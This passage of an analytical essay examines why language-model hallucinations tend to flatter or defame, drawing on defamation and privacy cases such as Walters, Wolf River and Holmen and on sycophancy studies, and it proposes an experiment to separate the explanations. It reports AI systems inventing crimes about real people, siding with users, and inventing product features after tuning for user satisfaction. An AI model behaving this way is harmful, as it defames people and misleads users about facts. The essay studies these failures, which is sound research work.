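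Riehl wanted the same kind of text both times, but the summary was accurate when the model had the document, and the false accusations appeared only when it didn't. The genre alone didn't cause the error, but it probably explains why the error was damaging rather than flattering.

The next day Riehl and Walters entered the exact same prompts, and the false claim did not recur. Walters may have been as arbitrary a choice as an invented award. OpenAI reports only that this error did not come back, so we can't tell whether further attempts would have produced accusations against other people.

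Walters lost for reasons unrelated to why the model accused him. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that the judge held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage.

### Searches for "lawsuit" and "scam"

Wolf River Electric's case concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's software writes above its search results. The complaint attached to the *Summons* (2025) reproduces several. In each, the software treated the assumption in the search as true and added details to match.

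| Words searched with the company's name | What the summary supplied |
|---|---|
| "lawsuit" | A current lawsuit by the Minnesota attorney general over deceptive sales |
| "lawsuit Minnesota settlement" | Court judgments that had returned over $300,000 to consumers |
| "lawsuit update today" | A "current status", namely that the case was still ongoing |
| "sued by attorney general" | A filing date of March 2024, although other summaries gave 2022 |

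The attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022 but had never sued Wolf River. Google's summaries cited pages about the 2022 case. According to the complaint, two of the four sources for one summary never mention Wolf River. The software apparently applied a real accusation to the wrong company.

Some of the people who saw these summaries may not have been looking for a lawsuit. Google's autocomplete suggested "lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name, and the web address of one search indicates that the user had typed only "wolf river". Google told users that its suggestions reflect common searches. If a false summary led worried customers to search for the lawsuit, their searches could therefore keep the suggestion in place and lead more people to the summary.

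The Munich case followed the same pattern. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results*, Google's autocomplete suggested "scam" after the publishers' names, and the AI summary began with "Yes" before listing subscription traps and poor customer service. UTS (2026), an Australian university, explains that the summary drew on a warning notice about a different company. Google plans to appeal and holds that the case concerns narrow, specific errors, according to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

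These cases fit the genre account, since an answer about a lawsuit or a scam normally describes wrongdoing. They fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the software's answers match whatever the question assumes. Searching for the same companies with the word "award" would partly test this. If the summaries then invented awards, the searcher's assumption would be enough to explain why some false claims are flattering and others damaging, though genre might also contribute.

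### Neutral questions

Arve Hjalmar Holmen lives in Norway and has never held public office or sought publicity. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that the privacy organisation noyb filed on his behalf, nobody has ever accused him of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it answered that he had "gained attention due to a tragic event". It said that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and that he was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder a third.

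Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, two of them with an age gap similar to the one in the answer, but the rest of the answer is false. He hadn't asked about a crime, so the genre account can't explain this answer the way it explains the one about Walters. The answer also did nothing to please him, although the model may not have known that he was asking about himself.

According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen made the search in August 2024, on a day when he also entered his brother's name and got several other false stories. noyb acknowledged that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer. If those searches included details of his family, that might explain how ChatGPT got some of the details right, but nobody has established this.

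On its case page, noyb (2025) lists the complaint as pending, with the Irish Data Protection Commission in charge since June 2025.

The case of James Keene, an author and, by his own account, a former FBI operative whose story became the television drama *Black Bird*, is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that a question about his net worth produced the answer that his name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". Other summaries allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women.

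Questions about net worth usually lead to celebrity profiles, where a murder conviction would be out of place. No court has tested Keene's allegations yet, but if his account is right, the damaging material did not come from the genre of the request.

### Crime reports and the style of news

A defender of the genre account might reply that these people's names had already appeared in reports of crime. That is plausible for Hood, who had exposed the bribery scandal that ChatGPT said he went to prison for. Accounts of the scandal probably mention him alongside the people who paid the bribes, so a model could connect him with the crime but get his role wrong. Keene is also known through a crime story, and a model could easily attribute one person's sentence to another in such a story.

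This reply has much less support in Holmen's case. In *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations*, the TechCrunch reporter Natasha Lomas (2025) writes that noyb searched newspaper archives for another person with whom ChatGPT might have confused Holmen, and found no explanation. The search may have missed something, but Holmen's full name is not common.

Walters also denies that there was any public controversy about fraud at the Second Amendment Foundation. He mentions allegations of mismanaged money at the National Rifle Association, a larger gun-rights group that he isn't affiliated with. The model may have based its story on those allegations, but that wouldn't explain why it named Walters as the culprit.

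Another reply is that the model wrote in the style of a news report. The wording of the answer Holmen received supports this. It describes a case that "shocked the local community and the nation", mentions wide media coverage, gives Norway's maximum penalty of 21 years, and ends with a remark about mental health. Newspapers often sum up murder cases this way. Starbuck's complaint also supports this reply. It alleges that Google's models cited nonexistent articles from mainstream news outlets, according to Particle.news' *Robby Starbuck Sues Google, Alleging AI Defamed Him With Fabricated Crimes*.

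But the accusation may have caused the news style, rather than the other way around. A model that had begun to describe a murder for any other reason would probably continue in the style of a crime report. Explaining the accusation by news style also doesn't explain why the model adopted that style when Holmen's question didn't ask for news.

A more promising explanation is that the model was following the conventions of short biographies, which have to show why their subjects are worth writing about. Most texts that answer "who is" questions are about people with some claim to fame, but Holmen had no public achievements or scandals to report. The answer's first sentence says that he "gained attention" before it mentions any death or crime, so the model may have been filling in the part where a biography explains its subject's fame.

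Models can also invent a pleasant claim to fame. When Lomas put the same question to a later version of ChatGPT, it found no information about Holmen on the first attempt, but on the second it called him "a Norwegian musician and songwriter" whose albums included *Honky Tonk Inferno*. The conditions differed from the original test because the newer version could search the web and had shown photos from music sites, perhaps of other people. Still, like the earlier answer that called him a murderer, this one gave a private man a false reason to be famous.

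If this explanation is right, a short biography has to give a reason the person is notable, and praise is only one way to do that. Genre could then still shape the false claims, but the theory would be weaker. Because it allows a model to invent either a murder or an album, it can't predict whether errors will tend to be flattering or damaging unless it also predicts how often each kind will appear.

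Access to the web changes the kind of mistake a model is likely to make. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began to search for people online. Google's summaries of Wolf River and the German publishers drew on web pages but still made false accusations. They attributed somebody else's misconduct to the company in the question, rather than inventing details to fill a gap in the model's knowledge.

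### Why harmful errors reach the courts

These cases prove that models make damaging errors, sometimes in answer to a neutral question. They can't show how often, because people have far more reason to report a false accusation of a crime than an invented award or degree. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Wolf River sued after losing business, including a $150,000 contract that a customer cancelled. If a model credited Ruth Calder, the invented chemistry teacher, with a prize she hadn't won, she would have no loss to sue over and might never hear of it.

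Lists of AI incidents also select for harm. In the OECD's monitor of such incidents, the entry *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) classifies Holmen's case as an incident because the system's output led directly to harm. A flattering falsehood that harmed nobody would not qualify on that ground.

The effect on the measured lean can be large. Let F and H again be the numbers of false claims that favour and harm their subjects, and let f and h be the shares of each that somebody reports. Then

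lean among reported errors = (fF − hH) / (fF + hH)

Suppose models made 900 flattering errors and 100 damaging ones, a true lean of +0.8. If people reported one in 1,000 of the flattering errors and one in ten of the damaging ones, we would expect 0.9 reports of flattering errors and 10 of damaging ones. The lean among reported errors would be about −0.83. Defamation cases include practically no flattering errors, so their lean is about −1 whatever models usually do.

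The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of damaging errors. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years, but suing is expensive, and many people never learn what a chatbot has written about them. Walters found out only because Riehl knew him and the head of the foundation.

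Data-protection complaints may be less skewed, because European law requires personal data to be accurate whether or not an error does harm. The first complaint that noyb filed about ChatGPT's false claims, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's wrong date of birth. But someone still has to notice an error and care enough to complain.

To estimate how often neutral questions produce damaging answers, a researcher would have to ask about many people and count every false claim. Monperrus counted the false claims in answers about himself and found several invented achievements but no invented misconduct. But he is a professor with a public record of research, while Holmen had no public record. A model may be more likely to invent a crime when the person has no career to embellish, so a fair sample would need to include many private people.

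## Explanations of the direction, and a test that would separate them

Language models have invented prizes for a news editor, an embezzlement in a summary of a lawsuit, and both a murder and a music career for the same private citizen. Five explanations could account for why such errors flatter or damage their subjects. The genre may call for details the model doesn't have, published texts may describe unusual people, training may reward pleasant answers, the model's answers may favor whoever is asking, or a false claim may make a better story. Several of these could be true at once, and most of the evidence fits more than one.

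### A slot that the genre leaves open

A model can get a detail wrong only if it gives one, and common tests encourage models to guess. Kalai and colleagues compare these guesses to students' bluffs in written exams, which are often specific, such as "September 30" where an honest student would write "Sometime in autumn". When they asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a title, a university and a year, and every title and year was wrong.

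None of those answers makes Kalai look better or worse. A genre gives an error a direction only when the missing detail reflects well or badly on the person. A reference letter needs an example of the candidate's success. A complaint needs an alleged wrong, which would explain why ChatGPT invented the embezzlement.

Medical experts who summarised the same articles as the models were much more restrained, so the genre can't have required everything the models added. Also, almost any false claim fits some slot if we name the slot after seeing the claim. A researcher could avoid this problem by listing each genre's slots in advance, from examples that people wrote, and checking whether the models' false claims fit them.

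The explanation also implies that a model should stop inventing successes once it has a real one. If the record of Ruth Calder, the fictional chemistry teacher, already included a regional prize, a letter about her could use that prize as its example. If a model still added a second and a third prize, the need to fill a gap would not explain them.

### The people who get written about

Errors can lean toward praise even if nothing in the model favours praise. Suppose that 60% of published biographies mention an award, but only 5% of the people whom users ask about have won one. A model has no information about a particular person, so it mentions an award at the published rate, whatever the truth. Then

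false awards = 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%  
missed awards = 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%

The model errs upward in 57% of biographies and downward in 2%, which gives a lean of (57 − 2) / (57 + 2), or +0.93. If the 2% only omit the award, they contain no false claim about it, and the lean is +1.

More generally, if p is the share of published texts that mention an award and t is the share of people asked about who have one,

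false awards − missed awards = p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

The direction therefore depends only on which share is larger. If users asked the same model about a group in which 90% had won awards, it would err upward in 6% of biographies and downward in 36%, for a lean of −0.71. A less random model would make more errors about the original group. If it always chose the likelier option, it would put an award in every biography, and 95% of them would be wrong.

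The same arithmetic can produce false accusations. Suppose that newspapers are almost the only publications that name private citizens, and that 30% of the texts about such people mention a crime, although only 2% of them have committed one. A model that attributed crimes at the published rate would falsely accuse 29.4% of these people and wrongly clear 1.4%. The explanation is attractive because it covers both the professor with an invented grant and the private man with an invented murder conviction. But these figures are made up, and the argument needs real values of p and t for the same kind of person.

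Some evidence suggests that a model can lean towards favourable judgements after pretraining alone. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge research proposals, using 327 rated by experts. The base version of Qwen3.5 recognised 92.5% of the sound proposals but only 19.0% of the weak ones. The version tuned to follow instructions scored almost the same, at 92.8% and 19.2%. Published research consists largely of ideas that worked well enough to publish, so a model trained on it might well tend to rate proposals as good, though the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

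A more aggressive prompt reversed the pattern. The base model then recognised 98.7% of the weak proposals but only 3.4% of the sound ones. The training text was the same in both conditions, so the prompt matters too, and an unrepresentative sample can't be the whole explanation.

### Training that rewards pleasant answers

Preference tuning is further training that rewards answers that human or automated raters prefer. If raters like cheerful answers, a tuned model might fill gaps with cheerful claims in every genre.

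Raters do seem to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred a model that validated them unconditionally. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ELEPHANT framework, found that the rated answers used in tuning reward such behaviour. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the programs that stand in for human raters overvalue excessive agreement, padding and vagueness. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), training a chat model to earn more "love" reactions made its tone more positive and added exclamation marks, but hardly changed the length of its answers.

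Those results concern tone and agreement. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring invented facts. In its simulated shop, a model advised customers who wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 5G support. The researchers varied whether the model's data listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or omitted the feature. They then compared the claims Llama-3-8b made before and after they tuned it for users' immediate satisfaction.

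| What the data said about the feature | Before: claimed good / claimed bad | After: claimed good / claimed bad |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% / 3.7% | 97.8% / 1.2% |
| Nothing | 20.9% / 16.8% | 84.5% / 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% / 61.9% | 67.9% / 25.8% |

When the data gave no evidence either way, every firm claim was unsupported. The lean of those claims was (20.9 − 16.8) / (20.9 + 16.8), or +0.11, before tuning and +0.87 afterwards. Unsupported claims also rose from 37.7% of answers to 90.3%. When the data were conclusive, the lean of the false claims rose from +0.52 to +0.97.

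Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model would answer if asked directly about the feature. Those answers had not become nearly as inaccurate as the sales advice, so the tuning seems to have mainly changed what the model reported. This is the clearest measurement of a change in direction in any of these studies.

It still doesn't single out preference tuning as a general cause. The customer wanted the feature, so a positive claim also pleased the person asking, and a shop assistant's advice is a genre that leans toward praise. The tuning also had an unusually narrow aim, which was immediate satisfaction in one kind of conversation.

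Ordinary preference tuning may have a much smaller effect. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. On ELEPHANT's measures of social sycophancy, the base models scored 41–53%. They scored 75–84% after training on example answers and 74–88% after the preference tuning that followed. Across three benchmarks and three models, preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

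In a test where the user objected to a correct answer, all three models abandoned it more often as base models, before any later training, than they did afterwards. Yang and colleagues also found that the training datasets with the strongest internal signs of sycophancy were all collections of example answers. Their results shift much of the blame from raters' preferences to the examples that developers choose. But they measure only favour toward the user, and a model could treat third parties differently.

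Preference tuning can also make text less emotional. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) found that two common tuning methods weakened the sentiment in summaries, by 25–30% with one and 30–40% with the other. Neutral wording makes the subject of a damning report look better and the subject of a glowing one look worse, so this effect has no fixed direction.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared base and tuned models directly, but their measure has a flaw. They asked for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail, and scored optimism as

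score = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

The score equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100. A model that gives success 80% and failure 40% scores +20, but so does one that gives success 40% and failure 80%, even though the second model rates failure as more likely. Tuning lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models. Tuning therefore affects the consistency of probability estimates differently in the two families, but these results don't show that it makes models more or less hopeful.

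### Siding with the person who asks

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge people more gently when addressing them directly. They used 200 posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first commented on each post as a stranger's, then received the same post as a message from the user.

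The models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical verdicts when the user was the person at fault. GPT-5 had judged 143 of the authors to be in the wrong, and it dropped that judgement for about 58 of them when they were the user. Shifts in the other direction were rare. GPT-5 had cleared 57 authors, and it judged about two of them to be in the wrong when they were the user.

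Part of this gap may come from the difference in prompts. The first condition's prompt included a request to comment on someone's actions, while the second contained only the post. An assessment and a chat are different genres, and people also criticise less when nobody has asked them to. Mood can add to the effect. Giving Gemini information about the user's recent emotional state raised its rate of sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points.

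Asking about a conflict from both sides avoids changing the request. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* used 1,000 conflicts, each told once by each party, and counted how often a model cleared both parties. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of cases through its API but in only 43.0% through its public chat service. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat service than through the API. Results from one interface may therefore poorly reflect what most users see.

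But a model that is lenient toward everyone would clear both parties too. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) has a better design for ruling this out. Its prompts contain both parties' accounts of the same facts and label one party "me" and the other "them". The researchers swap the labels and the order of the accounts, so general leniency can't explain a preference for whichever party is labeled "me".

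Other experiments suggest that pleasing the user is only part of the explanation. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models gave in to a false opinion more often when it began "I believe" than when it began "They believe". According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), however, models also adopt claims that the prompt attributes to other sources, and they side more often with an apparently reliable source than with a user who disagrees with it. On this view, models give too much weight to whatever the prompt asserts, including the user's opinion.

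Cheng and colleagues found that models accepted the assumptions in a request for advice 90% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Accepting a user's assumptions could also explain the false lawsuits that appeared when people searched for a company's name and "lawsuit". People who make such a search don't necessarily want the company to be guilty.

How much models praise the user also depends on the task. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excess praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's answers about moral reasoning and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's, far above either model's overall rate. In one example, a teacher offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that it had "a poetic, contemplative quality". A fixed habit of siding with the user would not vary so much between tasks. The conventions of discussing someone's ideas probably encourage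 it more than those of marking a sum.

### A false claim that makes a better story

The last explanation is that models fill gaps with whatever holds a story together. The main evidence is Sui and colleagues' comparison of dialogue, some of whose narrativity (story-likeness) scores appeared earlier. Each score is the probability that a text is a story, as estimated by a program trained on Reddit posts.

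| Collection | Who wrote the false replies | Average score, false | Average score, truthful | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | People and older models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 |

False replies scored higher in all three collections, but the ones people wrote don't show what a model does when it lacks information. The false replies in HaluEval don't show this either, because researchers had ChatGPT write them as plausible falsehoods for a test. HaluEval is also the only collection whose false replies all came from a chatbot, and it has the smallest gap in scores.

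The link between story-likeness and coherence is weaker still. It is statistically significant across about 65,000 replies, but the statistical model has a pseudo-R² of 0.004, so story-likeness barely predicts how coherent a reply is. Sui and colleagues decline to say that one causes the other.

Their broader suggestion, that confabulation is closely linked to a talent for storytelling, has since been tested on a large scale. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 prompts, including some that asked for a story within a fixed set of facts. They scored each response for new ideas that the prompt allowed and for unsupported content. On all 55 prompts with enough variation to compare, the more imaginative responses tended to have less unsupported content, with a median correlation of −0.63.

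Some of that correlation could come from the scoring, because a response earns full credit for imagination only if its ideas pass a check for support. After Tang and colleagues adjusted for components that the two scores share, 23 links between particular kinds of imagination and hallucination remained, and 22 of them were negative. So better storytellers don't seem to confabulate more. But the test doesn't show what kinds of false claims they still make, and these may still be the ones that suit the plot.

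The car crashes and hospital beds in Renze's memoir entries support this narrower version, since they are hard to explain as praise, as a result of tuning models to be pleasant, or as service to the woman who asked for the book. But the setback an anecdote needs is also a slot to fill, so this explanation overlaps with the first. The two differ mainly in what they predict when the genre stays the same and the format changes from a story to a list.

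### An experiment to separate them

A useful experiment would give every writer the same facts and change one thing at a time. The subjects should be invented, like Calder, so that the model can't have read about them and every addition is unsupported. Each record should include faults as well as successes and be labeled as complete. The documents should all be the same length, since a longer one has more room for errors.

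The genres should include some that praise (a reference letter and an obituary), some that assess (an inspection report), and some that accuse (a formal complaint and a disciplinary charge). Tuned models may refuse to write the accusing ones or may soften them, since *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such models can't fully play malicious characters. A researcher should therefore record refusals and softened complaints separately. Otherwise, the few complaints a model did write might give a misleading picture of whether its false claims tend to flatter.

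The test should compare documents written by the same model after each stage of training, which is possible with the open models that Yang and colleagues used. A base model doesn't reliably follow requests, so every version should be given the record and the opening line of the document, and continue from there. Base and tuned models also differ in style, so raters should score the claims, not the wording.

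The test should compare requests from the document's subject, a stranger, and a rival for the subject's job. The genre usually indicates who is asking, because people seldom request complaints about themselves, so the test needs unusual combinations. Calder might request a mock complaint about herself to rehearse for a hearing, and a colleague who wants the same promotion might have to write her reference. The mock complaint will still contain invented faults if the genre controls the direction of the false claims, but it will be lenient if the model favors whoever is asking.

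People should write some of the documents too, from the same records and requests. Head teachers would be better than students for the letters, because they know the genre. The writers' pay shouldn't depend on how favourable the documents are.

For scoring, an assistant would turn each addition into a plain sentence, such as "She won a regional prize", so that raters couldn't tell which genre it came from. They would mark it as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Misfortunes need their own category, and so do opinions, which no record can support. The outcome is the lean defined at the start, favourable minus unfavourable false claims, divided by their sum. Unsupported claims count as false, since the record is complete. If there are n non-neutral claims, the standard error of the lean is roughly

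√((1 − lean²) / n)

A researcher would need about 175 such claims in each condition to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 between two conditions. Takano found 6.8 unsupported claims per résumé, and at that rate each condition would need about 26 documents. The actual number would be somewhat higher because some claims are neutral and claims in the same document tend to be alike. The researcher should report the counts alongside the lean, which is undefined for a model that makes no unsupported claims.

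### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each explanation, taken alone, expects the lean or the inventions to change.

| Change in the experiment | Slot to fill | Unusual people in print | Preference tuning | Siding with the asker | Better story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference letter becomes complaint | Turns negative | Stays positive | Stays positive | Little change | Turns negative |
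| Base model becomes tuned model | Little change | Little change | More positive | More positive if the subject is asking | Little change |
| Subject asks, then rival asks | Little change | Little change | Little change | Turns negative | Little change |
| Record includes a real prize | Fewer invented successes | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Prompt says that prizes are rare | Other successes replace prizes | Fewer invented prizes | Little change | Little change | Little change |
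| List becomes anecdote | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | More setbacks and recoveries |
| People write instead of models | Similar lean | Smaller lean | Smaller lean | Similar if they want to please the asker | Similar lean |

The people in published complaints are also unusual, since most of them gave someone a reason to complain. If a model learns separately what the subjects of complaints are like, this unrepresentative sample would also make its false claims about them lean negative, so complaints do less to separate the two explanations than they seem to. Stating in the prompt that prizes are rare, or that inspectors find serious faults in only 2% of teachers, would help to tell the explanations apart. Cho and Koshiyama found that every model repeated a probability accurately when the prompt stated it, but it is less certain that a model would also use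 the figure when writing a letter.

The effects may also combine. Tuning might have no effect on letters, which already lean strongly toward praise, but remove invented faults from complaints. An average over all genres would then show a modest effect of tuning without showing that it came from complaints. The planted job requirements in résumés add a similar complication, since a prompt can supply its own slots. The requests should therefore name the genre without describing an ideal candidate or villain.

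### Parts of the experiment that researchers have run

No published study appears to meet all these conditions, but several meet some of them. Belem and colleagues changed the genre while keeping the facts fixed, but they measured certainty, not praise. Liang and colleagues fixed the facts, counted errors in both directions and compared the same model before and after tuning, but only for shopping advice.

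The relation between the asker and the subject has had more attention. Li and colleagues compared the user with a stranger, and the experiment with "me" and "them" compared the user with a rival. Both measured judgements of behaviour, so neither shows whether a model would invent a fact to support the side it takes. Yang and colleagues tested models for agreement and validation at every stage of training, but did not ask them to write about a third person.

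A small first version would need one tuned model, two genres and two askers. Calder and her rival would each request reference letters for Calder and complaints about her, for roughly 100 documents in total. If the letters praised her and the complaints accused her regardless of who asked, siding with the asker could not be the main cause. Invented faults in the letters her rival requested, and invented excuses in the complaints Calder requested, would instead rule out genre as the main cause.
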